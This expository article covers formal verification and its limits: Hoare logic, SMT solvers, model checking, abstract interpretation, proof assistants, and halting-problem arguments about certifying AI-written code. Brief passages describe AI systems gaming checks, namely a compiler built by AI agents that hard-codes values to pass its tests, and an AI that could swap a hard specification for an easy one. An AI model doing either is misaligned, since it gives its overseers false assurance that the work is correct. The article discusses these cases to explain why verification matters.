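# Formal verification of software for safety, and its limits for AI systems and for all general-purpose computation

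## What it means to prove a program safe

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets a written specification for every input and state that a mathematical model allows. A computer normally checks the proof. Engineers have applied the method to operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries, where one mistake can affect millions of machines. They have mostly not used it elsewhere because the proofs took so much labour. AI systems are changing that because they now write much new code and can also write proofs about it. Some researchers go further and want computers to refuse to run any program, including an AI system, without a proof that it is safe. The value of this requirement would depend on what such a proof establishes.

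Every claim of formal verification has the form "program P satisfies specification S in model M." The specification is a statement, in a formal language, of what the program must or must not do. The model is the proof's mathematical description of the programming language, the machine and the surroundings. If somebody calls software "verified" without naming S and M, readers cannot tell what has been proved.

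*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura 2026) gives a recent example. Leo de Moura created Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs. A colleague of his had Claude, a general-purpose AI, translate the compression library zlib from C into Lean and prove that compressing and then decompressing any data shorter than 1024³ bytes, at any compression level, returns the original data. Here P is the Lean code, S is the property Claude proved, including the size limit, and M is Lean's mathematical account of how its programs compute. De Moura attributes the size limit to how the AI built the proof, and by June Lean (2026) had presented a version in which the caller chooses the limit.

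The theorem covers more files than anyone could test, but it does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original. A pair of functions that merely copied their input would also satisfy it.

Specifications can be weaker still. Hillel Wayne's *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) gives the example of a function called inc, declared to take an integer and return an integer. That declaration is a specification, and the compiler automatically proves that the code meets it. If the programmer writes x − 1 instead of x + 1, the function still meets the specification, so it is still correct in the technical sense.

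Testing, by contrast, means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. This doesn't show what happens on the other inputs. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years. Real systems are far larger. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer writing in Communications of the ACM, cites an estimate of 10⁴⁰ possible states for one aircraft collision-avoidance system. De Moura also worries that an AI system can fit the code it writes to whatever tests it will face. He reports that a C compiler built by AI agents contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite. One advantage of testing over proof is that a test runs the actual program on an actual machine, so nobody has to get M right first.

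### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists use "safety" in a narrow technical sense, which Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made exact. In Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, a run of a program is an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops counts as repeating its last state forever), and a property is simply a set of runs. A program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. The general form then becomes a statement about sets:

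Runs(P, M) ⊆ S

where Runs(P, M) is everything P can do according to the model.

A safety property is a claim that some specific bad event never happens during any run. Examples in *Formal Specification*, lecture slides by Tripakis (2019), include that a program never divides by zero and that a voltage never exceeds a limit K. Safety properties are defined by how they can be violated: every violation happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be repaired later in the run. If a run σ breaks the property, then there is some number i such that every run beginning with the first i states of σ also breaks it.

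A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, for example that every request eventually gets a response. No finite part of a run can violate it, because the response might still come. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, a program is fully correct if it never finishes with a wrong answer (safety) and it always finishes (liveness).

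The split matters because a program can satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. For example, a search routine that loops forever never returns a wrong answer. The "bad event" also need not be bad in the ordinary sense. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is serving requests out of order.

### One line of code in two models

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. Each round computes a midpoint between two positions, low and high. The obvious formula is (low + high) / 2, rounded down, and the specification requires only that the midpoint lie between low and high.

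Take M to be ordinary arithmetic, in which integers can be as large as one likes. If 0 ≤ low ≤ high, then

2 × low ≤ low + high ≤ 2 × high

and halving and rounding down gives low ≤ midpoint ≤ high. That is the whole proof.

If M is instead 32-bit signed arithmetic, the largest number is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, and a sum that passes this limit wraps round by subtracting 2³². SBV, a tool that can search for such cases, finds low = 1,073,741,832 and high = 1,107,296,257. Their sum is 2,181,038,089, which wraps to −2,113,929,207. Half of that, rounded down, is −1,056,964,604, which can't be a list position because it is negative. The true midpoint, about 1.09 billion, is within the limit. The same code therefore provably meets the specification in one model and violates it in the other.

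Joshua Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, recounts that Jon Bentley proved a binary search containing exactly this line correct in the textbook *Programming Pearls*, and then tested it. Bloch had written the same line into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke somebody's program. The line fails only on lists of roughly a billion elements or more, which hardly anyone had in the 1980s. Bentley's proof was informal, and no machine checked it. Bertrand Meyer, on the blog of Communications of the ACM, points out that Bentley had called the proof "unfinished by some standards" and named word overflow among the things it left open.

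The fix is to compute low + (high − low) / 2. This gives the same number in ordinary arithmetic, but no step exceeds high, so it also works in 32 bits.

Whether a modern verifier would have caught the mistake depends on how its user chooses to model integers. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, has standard integers with no upper limit. In *Binary Search Variants*, Dasdan (2026) added the 32-bit limit to the program as a condition to prove, and Dafny then rejected the old formula and accepted the repaired one. In Go, the int type has 32 bits on some systems and 64 on others. The old formula passes in the Viper Project's *Binary Search*, a tutorial for the Go verifier Gobra, because Gobra checks for overflow only if the user turns that check on. The Viper Project's *Overflow Checking* turns it on, and for a list of 2³¹ elements the program then passes if Gobra treats int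 as 64 bits and fails if it treats int as 32 bits.

Dasdan notes that Python's standard library still contains the old formula. It is harmless there because Python's integers grow as needed, but copying it into Java or C introduces the bug.

Even Bloch's correction had a fault of this sort. His first version for C added two signed numbers and assumed a particular result if the sum overflowed, but the C standard leaves that result undefined. Bloch changed the code in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

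The original error can be described as a flaw in the specification, which should have required "no overflow", or in the model, which should have used 32-bit integers. Wayne thinks either description is acceptable. In practice, checking both the specification and the model is useful.

### What a proof asks people to trust

A verification method is sound if it never accepts a program that violates the property being checked. It is complete if it accepts every program that satisfies the property. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a method that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete. Soundness also depends on how the method models the computer. With its overflow check off, Gobra may be sound for mathematical integers, but it will still accept programs that fail on a real computer because their integers overflow.

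Tools for proving programs correct generally aim for soundness and accept that they will sometimes reject correct programs, so a failed verification is weak evidence of a bug. *Example*, from the guide to the Rust verifier Verus, shows this with a correct binary search. The search passes when the programmer defines a sorted list by comparing any two positions. If the programmer compares only neighbouring positions, which is equivalent, Verus runs out of resources and reports an error.

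Better engineering would fix that failure, but it cannot fix all such failures. Most programming languages, including Python, are Turing-complete, meaning they can express any computation that a Turing machine can perform, given enough time and memory. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical definition of a mechanical procedure. A language that offers only basic arithmetic and loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start is not Turing-complete. Some questions about programs in Turing-complete languages are undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case.

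Checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if each step follows the rules of the logic. Lean's is called its kernel, and de Moura gives its size as a few thousand lines. It rejects a wrong step whether a professor or an unreliable AI wrote the proof. The checker itself could have a bug, so programmers have written independent ones in other languages. De Moura told Lorica (2026), in the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that two checkers for Lean are themselves verified and a third is on the way.

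The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof's conclusion to hold for the real system. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) proposes software whose users would need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. The developers of seL4, a verified microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system), give a longer list in *What the Proofs Assume*. It includes about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of code that runs at start-up, the processor, and any device that can write to memory directly. Separately from this list, the developers assume that the logic is consistent and that the prover checks this proof correctly. They consider the listed items much more likely to cause problems.

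The longer list is the better guide to a running machine. A checker can confirm that P satisfies S in M, but not that M matches the physical computer. The seL4 developers say that, even with proof, "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

### Three meanings of "safe"

Arguments about provably safe software tend to shift between claims of very different strength. June Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that "verified" is overloaded, because people apply it to anything from "no division by 0" to a proof that all possible behaviours are as the specification expects. "Safe" is also overloaded, and it covers a wider range of claims.

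In the weakest sense, a safe program does not crash or corrupt memory. The standard example of corruption is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the block of memory set aside for its data. The *Secure by Design Alert* from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes buffer overflows as a prevalent defect that regularly leads to system compromise, and says that memory-safe languages, whose rules exclude such errors, can prevent the whole class. The NSA (2025), the US signals-intelligence agency, has joined CISA in urging developers to adopt these languages. The midpoint bug shows how they help. Bloch explains that in C the negative position leads to a memory access with unpredictable results, while Java stops with an error. The Java program is still wrong and still crashes, but it does so without overwriting anything.

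In a stronger sense, proving a program safe means proving that it does what its specification requires. seL4's developers state that its binary code implements the behaviour in its abstract specification "and nothing more". They point out that such a proof also rules out buffer overflows, provided its assumptions hold. But a program can be free of memory errors and still violate its specification. Wayne's inc function, for example, never touches memory it shouldn't, but it subtracts one instead of adding one.

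In the sense that matters to the public, a program is safe if it causes no harm. Leveson argues that software alone cannot have this property, because harm comes from the physical system that the software controls. Her example is the inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe in that rocket. Engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, which led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite. She writes that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen in 40 years came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. The requirements were at fault, so a proof that the code met them would not have prevented the accidents.

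That is one engineer's experience, and it concerns accidents rather than deliberate attacks, in which intruders routinely exploit implementation errors such as the buffer overflows CISA describes. For accidents, though, her argument is hard to refute. To prove that a program causes no harm, somebody would have to define "harm" in the specification S and describe the relevant part of the world in the model M. Leveson points out that complete mathematical models of complex physical systems do not exist. The specification is also difficult to write because, as de Moura observes, for a medical device or a voting system it encodes values as well as logic, and people have to decide whose values to include.

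Suppose engineers prove that a drone's flight software never crashes or corrupts memory. They then have good grounds to expect the software to keep executing its instructions, but the proof is no evidence about whether those instructions will steer the drone into a crowd.

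## How a proof about code is built and checked

Most methods of proving things about code build on rules that Tony Hoare set out in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* in 1969. The rules let a person derive facts about a program from its text, one statement at a time. Hoare's example was a routine that divides whole numbers by repeated subtraction. Its four assignments and one loop are enough to show how later methods work and where they fail.

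### Hoare logic

A Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, is the claim that if the precondition P is true when the code C starts, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q is true at the end. For example, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is a true triple, where ":=" stores the value on its right in the variable on its left.

The rule for assignments works backwards from the condition Q that must be true after x := e. Replacing every x in Q with e gives the condition that must be true before the assignment. For example, if x ≤ 10 must be true after x := x + 1, then x + 1 ≤ 10 must be true before it, which means x ≤ 9. If one statement guarantees what the next one requires, a single triple covers both.

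Loops are harder, because nobody may know in advance how many rounds a loop will run. The loop rule therefore uses an invariant I, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that every round keeps true. If B is the condition for going round again, the rule is:

if {I and B} C {I}, then {I} while B do C {I and not B}

Here is the division routine:

```
q := 0
r := a
while r ≥ b do
    q := q + 1
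    r := r − b
```

The precondition is a ≥ 0 and b > 0. The postcondition is a = q × b + r and 0 ≤ r < b, so q is the quotient and r the remainder. The invariant is a = q × b + r and r ≥ 0. For a = 17 and b = 5, the routine runs like this:

| | q | r | q × b + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | 17 | 0 + 17 = 17 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 12 | 5 + 12 = 17 |
| After round 2 | 2 | 7 | 10 + 7 = 17 |
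| After round 3 | 3 | 2 | 15 + 2 = 17 |

The loop stops because 2 is less than 5, and 17 divided by 5 is indeed 3 with remainder 2.

That trace covers one input. A proof for all inputs has to establish three conditions, which *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) calls initiation, consecution and sufficiency. Initiation means that the invariant is true before the loop starts. At that point q = 0 and r = a, so the invariant becomes a = 0 × b + a and a ≥ 0. The first part is true by arithmetic, and the precondition guarantees the second.

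Consecution means that each round preserves the invariant. Working backwards from the end of a round, the assignment rule first replaces r with r − b and then q with q + 1. So before the round, this has to be true:

a = (q + 1) × b + (r − b) and r − b ≥ 0

The extra b's cancel, leaving a = q × b + r and r ≥ b. The first follows from the invariant, and the second is the loop condition. Sufficiency means that the invariant implies the postcondition once the loop stops. It does, because the loop stops only when r < b.

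Choosing the invariant takes judgement. "q = 0" is true at the start but fails after one round. "a = q × b + r" stays true after every round but is too weak on its own because it allows a negative remainder. Pirzada and colleagues point out that no algorithm can find an adequate invariant for every program.

Hoare's written proof has 12 lines, and he called it "excessively tedious". It uses a few facts about non-negative integers, such as x + 0 = x, which remain true for a machine's limited range of integers under all three treatments of overflow he considered. The routine's proof therefore holds for these machine integers as well as for ideal ones, unlike a proof of the midpoint formula in binary search.

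As Hoare acknowledged, the proof does not show that the program finishes. If a = 17 and b = 0, each round subtracts zero, so r stays at 17 while q climbs through 1, 2, 3 and so on. The invariant holds in every round, since 17 = q × 0 + 17, but so does the loop condition r ≥ b, so the loop never ends. Hoare's theorem has no precondition that excludes zero, but it is still correct because a triple covers only runs that finish. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, he proved a safety property but not the liveness property.

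Proving that the loop ends requires a termination measure, a whole number that gets smaller in every round but never goes below zero, so the rounds cannot continue forever. *Euclidean division*, Filliâtre's version of Hoare's example for the verifier Why3, adds the precondition b > 0 and uses r as the measure. Each round lowers r by b. If b were zero, r would stay the same, and the termination proof would fail for the same input that makes the program loop forever.

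### Sending the conditions to a solver

In Dafny and Verus, the programmer writes the code, the specification and the invariants, and software attempts the rest of the proof. The verifier works through the code with rules like Hoare's and produces formulas called verification conditions. If they are all true for all values of the variables, the program meets its specification. The condition for one round of the division loop is:

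if a = q × b + r and r ≥ 0 and r ≥ b, then a = (q + 1) × b + (r − b) and r − b ≥ 0

The verifier negates each condition and passes the result to an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. The solver searches for values that make a formula true, using built-in procedures for arithmetic and other common subjects. Z3 and cvc5 are the main SMT solvers in program verification. Because the condition was negated, any values the solver finds are a counterexample to it. If the solver returns "unsat", no such values exist, and the condition is true in every case.

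Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, show how a solver checks one condition. A Verus function goes through a list and keeps a number, ub, which it replaces whenever it meets a larger element. The invariant is that ub is at least as large as every element so far. The negated condition is that after the round for position i, some element up to and including position i is larger than the new ub. The solver calls that element's position j and splits the problem into two cases. If j is less than i, the invariant applies, so element j is no larger than the old ub, which is no larger than the new one. Otherwise j equals i, and the new ub is at least element i because of how the code computed it. Both cases contradict the negated condition, so the answer is "unsat". The actual query Verus generates for this step is about 6,000 lines long, mostly standard facts about lists and other data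 types.

A verifier can reject a correct program if the program lacks a loop invariant that the proof needs. Dafny's website gives the example of a method that finds the whole-number square root of N by starting from r = 0 and adding 1 for as long as (r + 1)² ≤ N. The postcondition is r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². The code and the specification are both right, but Dafny rejects the method until somebody adds the invariant r² ≤ N. Without it, Dafny can use only one fact about r after the loop, which is that the loop condition is false. That proves N < (r + 1)² but not r² ≤ N.

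Solvers also run out of time, usually because of statements that begin "for all". Such a statement has infinitely many instances, and the solver has to pick the useful ones. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) describes this choice as the primary source of both long running times and missed proofs in verifiers of this type. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, give a small example:

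for all x, f(x + 1) > f(x)
f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0

These lines contradict each other, because setting x to 0, 1 and 2 gives f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0. Solvers usually find such instances by pattern matching, applying the first line whenever a term of the form f(something) appears. So f(0) leads to f(1), then f(2), then f(3), which exposes the contradiction. Without the third line there is no contradiction, but the matching continues through f(4), f(5) and so on forever. Verifiers therefore limit the length of these chains, and the solver returns "unknown" beyond the limit. A low limit causes the solver to miss proofs, but a high limit can make the search very slow, because a statement that creates two new matching terms each time doubles the work at every level.

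The limit on chain length made some solvers unstable. They measured length in a way that depended on the order in which they explored the cases, so an irrelevant edit to a program could turn a proof into an "unknown". Cebeci and colleagues devised a measure that doesn't depend on the order, which removed 94% of these changes of outcome on a set of known unstable queries. Z3 has included it since version 5.0. Running time also varies between versions of a query with the same meaning. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) measured this variation in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* and found more of it in queries that are slow on average.

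*Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (2026) notes that timeouts frustrate programmers because they don't show which condition needs help. The missing help can look trivial. In *Dissect-and-Restore*, Wang, Guanciale and colleagues (2025) could not get Dafny to verify a loop that adds up a list until they inserted the assertion that the first n + 1 elements, with the last one removed, are the first n elements.

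### Model checking

A model checker needs a finite model of the system and a property to check, but no invariant. It starts from the possible initial states, computes every state that can follow them, and repeats this with each new state until no new ones appear. If it reaches a state that violates the property, it returns the path that led there, which is often the most useful result a verification tool can give an engineer. If it finishes without reaching one, the property is true of every run of the model.

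If each of the four variables in the division routine has 4 bits, they have 16 bits in total. That gives at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of values, which a computer can go through in about a second. If we remove the precondition b > 0, the checker also finds the endless loop. When b = 0, q counts up to 15 and wraps round to 0, which returns the program to a state the checker has already stored, so the program can repeat the cycle forever.

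A system with n bits can have up to 2ⁿ states. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal System Modeling*, calls this growth, known as state explosion, "the number 1 problem in formal verification". The state counts below are his. The times assume 100,000 states a second, which the mCRL2 toolset can exceed on some models, according to *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* (2026).

| System | States | Time to visit them all |
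|---|---|---|
| Circuit with 10 one-bit memory elements | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 0.01 seconds |
| 10 processes with 10 states each | 10¹⁰ | 28 hours |
| 20 processes with 10 states each | 10²⁰ | 32 million years |
| Program with three 32-bit integers | 2⁹⁶ ≈ 8 × 10²⁸ | 25 quadrillion years |

These are worst cases, because a system may never reach most of its possible states. *TraceFix* (2026) applied TLC, a model checker for the specification language TLA+, to protocols that groups of AI agents use to coordinate their work. The smallest protocol had 30 reachable states, and the largest, with seven agents, 17 channels and six locks, had 7.7 million. TLC checked every protocol in under a minute. Symbolic model checkers can handle more states by storing large sets of them as compact formulas or diagrams instead of listing them.

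Another way to avoid the explosion is to check only short runs. Bounded model checking turns the question "can the program reach a bad state within k steps?" into a formula for a solver. With a limit of ten rounds, it would cover 17 ÷ 5, which takes three rounds, but not 17 ÷ 1, which takes 17. An extension called k-induction can remove the limit by also proving that k good steps in a row always lead to another good one. That usually works only if somebody supplies a strong enough invariant, which is work that model checking had avoided.

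### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation avoids the explosion by giving up detail. The analyser runs the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of individual values. A common description is the interval, which records only the smallest and largest values a variable might have.

Suppose a program divides 17 by 5 with Hoare's routine and then computes 100 / r. The analyser has to determine whether r can be zero. At the top of the loop, r starts in the interval [17, 17]. The first pass subtracts 5, which gives [12, 12], and the smallest interval that covers both possibilities is [12, 17]. The next two passes widen it to [7, 17] and then [2, 17]. The loop body runs only when r is at least 5, so the following pass subtracts 5 from [5, 17] to get [0, 12], and the interval at the top becomes [0, 17]. Another pass changes nothing, so the analyser can stop. The loop ends when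 r is below 5, which leaves [0, 4], so the analyser cannot rule out zero.

This interval contains zero, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. The warning is a false alarm, because r takes only the values 17, 12, 7 and 2, and the program computes 100 / 2. The analyser raises it because an interval cannot record that r moves in steps of 5. An analyser that also tracked remainders would record that r always leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The only number from 0 to 4 with that property is 2, so the alarm would disappear.

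The interval for the quotient q grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] and never settles, because nothing in the description connects q to r. Analysers deal with this by "widening", which replaces the growing bound with infinity. The analysis then finishes, but it warns that q might overflow, which is also false.

Every approximation here, including the interval, contains all the values that can actually occur, which makes the method sound. It may also contain values that cannot occur, and these can cause false alarms. *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* explains that no automatic method of this kind can avoid false alarms entirely. Richer descriptions remove some of them. In *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers* (2024), the analyser Mopsa raises an alarm about a call to a C text function because intervals cannot establish that a string has an end marker. Switching to polyhedra,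 which record linear relations between variables, removes the alarm.

Richer descriptions take more computing time and don't always remove many false alarms. *Analyzing the Analyzers* (2026) compared intervals with zones and octagons, two descriptions that relate pairs of variables, and found that they removed only 1.1% to 1.3% of the false alarms from intervals. Tracking which binary digits of a number have a known value removed 12.9%, but also added a few new false alarms.

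### Interactive proof

The user of a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle states a theorem and gives the steps of the proof, so the tool doesn't need an automatic procedure that can handle the problem. Many steps are "tactics", small programs that each build a piece of the proof, for instance by splitting it into cases. The kernel then checks the complete proof.

Wang and colleagues' list-adding loop shows what this allows. Their specification defines the sum of a list as the first element plus the sum of the rest, but the loop adds elements from the other end. To connect the two, somebody has to prove that the sum of a list equals the sum of everything except the last element, plus the last element. Dafny could not prove this automatically. The natural proof is by induction, in which one assumes the claim for shorter lists and derives it for longer ones. Let L be a list that starts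 with x and continues with the list M. Then:

sum(L) = x + sum(M)
= x + (sum(M without its last element) + last element)
= (x + sum(M without its last element)) + last element
= sum(L without its last element) + last element

The first and last steps use the definition of the sum, the second uses the assumption for the shorter list M, and the third moves the brackets. A person sees at once to use induction on the length of the list, but an SMT solver normally does not use it unless somebody sets it up.

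The labour required limits this method. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that turning an informal mathematical proof into a machine-checked one multiplies the work by about 20, and reports that verifying large systems takes several person-years. The developers of seL4 took on work of this scale with Isabelle, as did those of the C compiler CompCert with Rocq.

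Recent tools are designed to leave only the hard parts of a proof to a person. Velvet, a verifier inside Lean, generates verification conditions, sends them to automatic tools, and turns whatever remains into ordinary Lean theorems. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) applies Velvet to a program that tests whether n is prime by trying divisors up to the square root of n. Velvet generates 15 conditions, and automatic tools prove 14. The last condition, which justifies stopping at the square root, is that a number greater than 1 is prime exactly when it has no divisor from 2 up to its square root. This is more a fact about numbers than about code, and it needs an interactive proof.

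### Finding a proof and checking one

If there are 20 plausible moves at each point in a proof, there are 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, possible 30-step sequences to search, but a computer checking a finished proof of that length only has to look at 30 steps. In Hoare's proof, for example, line 12 follows from lines 5 and 11 by the rule for consecutive statements, and the computer checks it by comparing the three formulas with the rule's pattern. The hard part was thinking of the invariant, but checking the proof doesn't require knowing how Hoare did that.

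Checking a proof takes little computation relative to its length, though the proof can be enormous. Checking is still so much easier than finding a proof that the proof can come from an unreliable source. A computer could even be set to accept a stranger's program only if it comes with a proof, an arrangement called proof-carrying code.

SMT solvers can be unreliable. Z3 has about 519,000 lines of code and cvc5 about 358,000, and Shah and colleagues note that researchers have found bugs in existing solvers. Program verifiers still accept a solver's "unsat" without checking a proof of it, partly because producing proofs slows the solver down. Shah and colleagues built a solver called Sundance, which has about 13,600 lines and produces a proof with every "unsat". On 4,086 Verus queries not used in its development, Sundance solved 90.2% within a minute. Z3 solved 97.7% when it produced proofs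 and 99.8% when it didn't, but the test favours Z3 because all the queries come from projects that developers had already verified with it. A separate checker accepted every proof Sundance produced in the evaluation except one, on which the checker ran out of time.

Proof assistants can use solvers without trusting them. Lean-SMT, by Mohamed and colleagues, translates a Lean goal into a query for the solver cvc5, then rebuilds cvc5's proof step by step as a Lean proof, which Lean's kernel checks. The rebuilding also catches translation errors. For instance, solvers assume that every type has at least one member, while Lean allows empty types. If a step depends on that assumption and Lean cannot confirm it, the rebuilding fails instead of producing a false theorem. Lean-SMT could rebuild only about 200 of cvc5's more than 660 proof rules, leaving any other steps to the user.

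A newer tool, described in *crush* (He, Zhang and Gupta, 2026), handles more of Lean's language and lets users add their own translations. It settled 709 of 754 verification conditions and produced kernel-checked proofs for 693 of those. The other 16 results depend on the solver and the translation being correct. Lean's own tactic grind proved 641, the most among the other tools that produce checked proofs. Grind searches for proofs inside Lean, so it needs no translation, but *Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean* (2026) notes that searching there can take longer.

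Language models are even less reliable than solvers, but their output can be checked in the same way. Pirzada and colleagues use a model to generate loop invariants, which the model checker ESBMC then accepts or rejects. A wrong invariant wastes time but cannot make ESBMC accept a faulty program. With an open-weight model on one local machine, the system solved 431 of 499 problems. In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), AI agents write the program, its invariants and any Lean proofs that cvc5 cannot supply. The best setup, which used Claude 4.5 Opus, solved 74% of the tasks in Verina, a benchmark for verified programming. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so this figure is better read as a lower bound on what the method can now achieve.

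An untrusted author can supply the proof, but someone else has to decide what statement it must prove. If the AI may also edit the specification, it can replace a hard theorem with an easy one, and the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong claim. Specifications written in good faith also need checking. Feng and colleagues found defects in roughly 10% of the reference specifications in the benchmarks Verina and CLEVER.

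### How the methods compare

The methods that need the least human work narrow the problem. Abstract interpretation restricts the properties it checks, which is why Airbus could use the analyser Astrée on flight-control software. Model checking allows richer properties but restricts the system to a manageable number of states. Solver-based verifiers and proof assistants can establish that a program does exactly what its specification requires, but a person or an AI system must supply the ideas for the proof. Solver-based verifiers scale to large programs mainly by checking each function separately, so the size of a single function matters more than the size of the whole program.

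| Method | Work left to the author | What it can prove | Size of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoare logic by hand | All of it | Full correctness, including termination | A few dozen lines |
| Verification conditions and an SMT solver | Specification, invariants, hints | Full correctness, if the solver can handle the conditions | Large programs, one function at a time |
| Model checking | Model and property | Safety and liveness of a finite model | Protocols, circuits and small programs |
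| Abstract interpretation | Sorting real alarms from false ones | Mostly simple safety properties, such as no overflow | Very large programs |
| Interactive proof | Specification and every step that tactics cannot find | Anything the author can state and prove in the logic | Whole kernels and compilers, with years of work |

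## What the halting problem rules out and what it leaves possible

Each of these methods either needs ideas from a person or limits what it can check. Better tools can reduce the labour, but no tool can remove the trade-off completely, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved this in 1936. His theorem rules out much less than people often claim when they cite it as a reason why nobody can verify software or AI.

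### The halting theorem

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops. The halting problem is to decide, from a program's text and an input, whether the program halts on that input. Suppose somebody had written a perfect solution, halts(P, x), which always finishes and returns true if program P halts on input x and false if it doesn't. A program's text is just data, so a program can take any program's text as its input, including its own. One could then write:

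```
contrary(P):
    if halts(P, P):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

When contrary runs on its own text, halts gives the wrong answer. If halts(contrary, contrary) returns true, contrary loops forever, and if it returns false, contrary stops. A halts function that is always right therefore cannot exist.

The argument assumes nothing about how `halts` works, so it applies even if `halts` is an AI system far more capable than any person, since anything that runs on a computer is an algorithm. Randomness doesn't help either. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers how a gatekeeper could decide which AI-written programs may run. It shows that a randomised method with at least a 2/3 chance of being right about each program would yield a method that is always right, which the argument rules out.

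If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does. But a program that is still running after a billion steps might halt on the next one, so running it can never confirm that it runs forever. No other procedure can confirm this for every program that does. If one could, running it alongside the program until either finished would always determine whether the program halts, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible.

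### From halting to safety

Suppose the forbidden act is erasing the disk, and somebody offers a perfect checker for the safety property "this program never erases the disk". To find out whether some program Q halts on input x, write this program and give it to the checker:

```
run Q on x inside a simulator
erase the disk
```

For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q in a simulator, where Q can't access the real disk, and then erases the disk on its last line. The computer reaches that line only if Q halts, so the new program is safe exactly when Q never halts. A perfect safety checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker exists.

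Henry Gordon Rice published a more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers every property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends only on what a program does and not on how it is written. No algorithm can decide for all programs whether they have such a property. To see why, suppose that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Choose a program G that has the property, and write a new program that first simulates Q on x and then behaves exactly like G. If Q halts, the new program does what G does, so it has the property. If Q never halts, the new program loops forever and lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore again decide whether Q halts.

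A computer can, however, easily check properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines or contains an erase command. The second check is useful because, if the language has no other way to erase the disk, a program without the command is safe. The check also rejects some safe programs, those that contain the command but never run it.

So no algorithm is sound, complete and certain to finish for all programs in a Turing-complete language. For a safety property, letting the checker run forever on unsafe programs doesn't help. If it accepted every safe program and no unsafe one, somebody could run it alongside the program under test until either the checker accepted or the program violated the property. That would always decide in finite time whether the program was safe, which is impossible.

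A sound checker must therefore miss some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one. The program searches for evidence that would make the checker accept it, and does the forbidden thing if the search succeeds. If the checker accepted this program, the program would be unsafe, so a sound checker never accepts it. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe. The program can also be short. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, each missed program was less than 950 characters longer than its checker.

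Liveness properties are harder still, because no finite part of a run can violate them. Watching a program also cannot confirm that it "eventually answers every request", because there is always another request. Pérez-Acle proves that no other kind of checkable evidence can confirm violations for all programs that violate such a property, or compliance for all programs that satisfy it.

A program can defeat a checker without referring to it. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes every feasible test, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

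### Particular programs

None of this prevents anyone from verifying a particular program. Hoare's division routine is written in a Turing-complete language, and its proof takes 12 lines. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

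People have even settled the halting problem for large collections of programs. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the longest a Turing machine with five states and two symbols can run on a blank tape before halting is 47,176,870 steps. The proof, which the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) checked, decides for each of 181,385,789 machines whether it halts. No algorithm can compute this maximum for every number of states, so each larger case may need new ideas.

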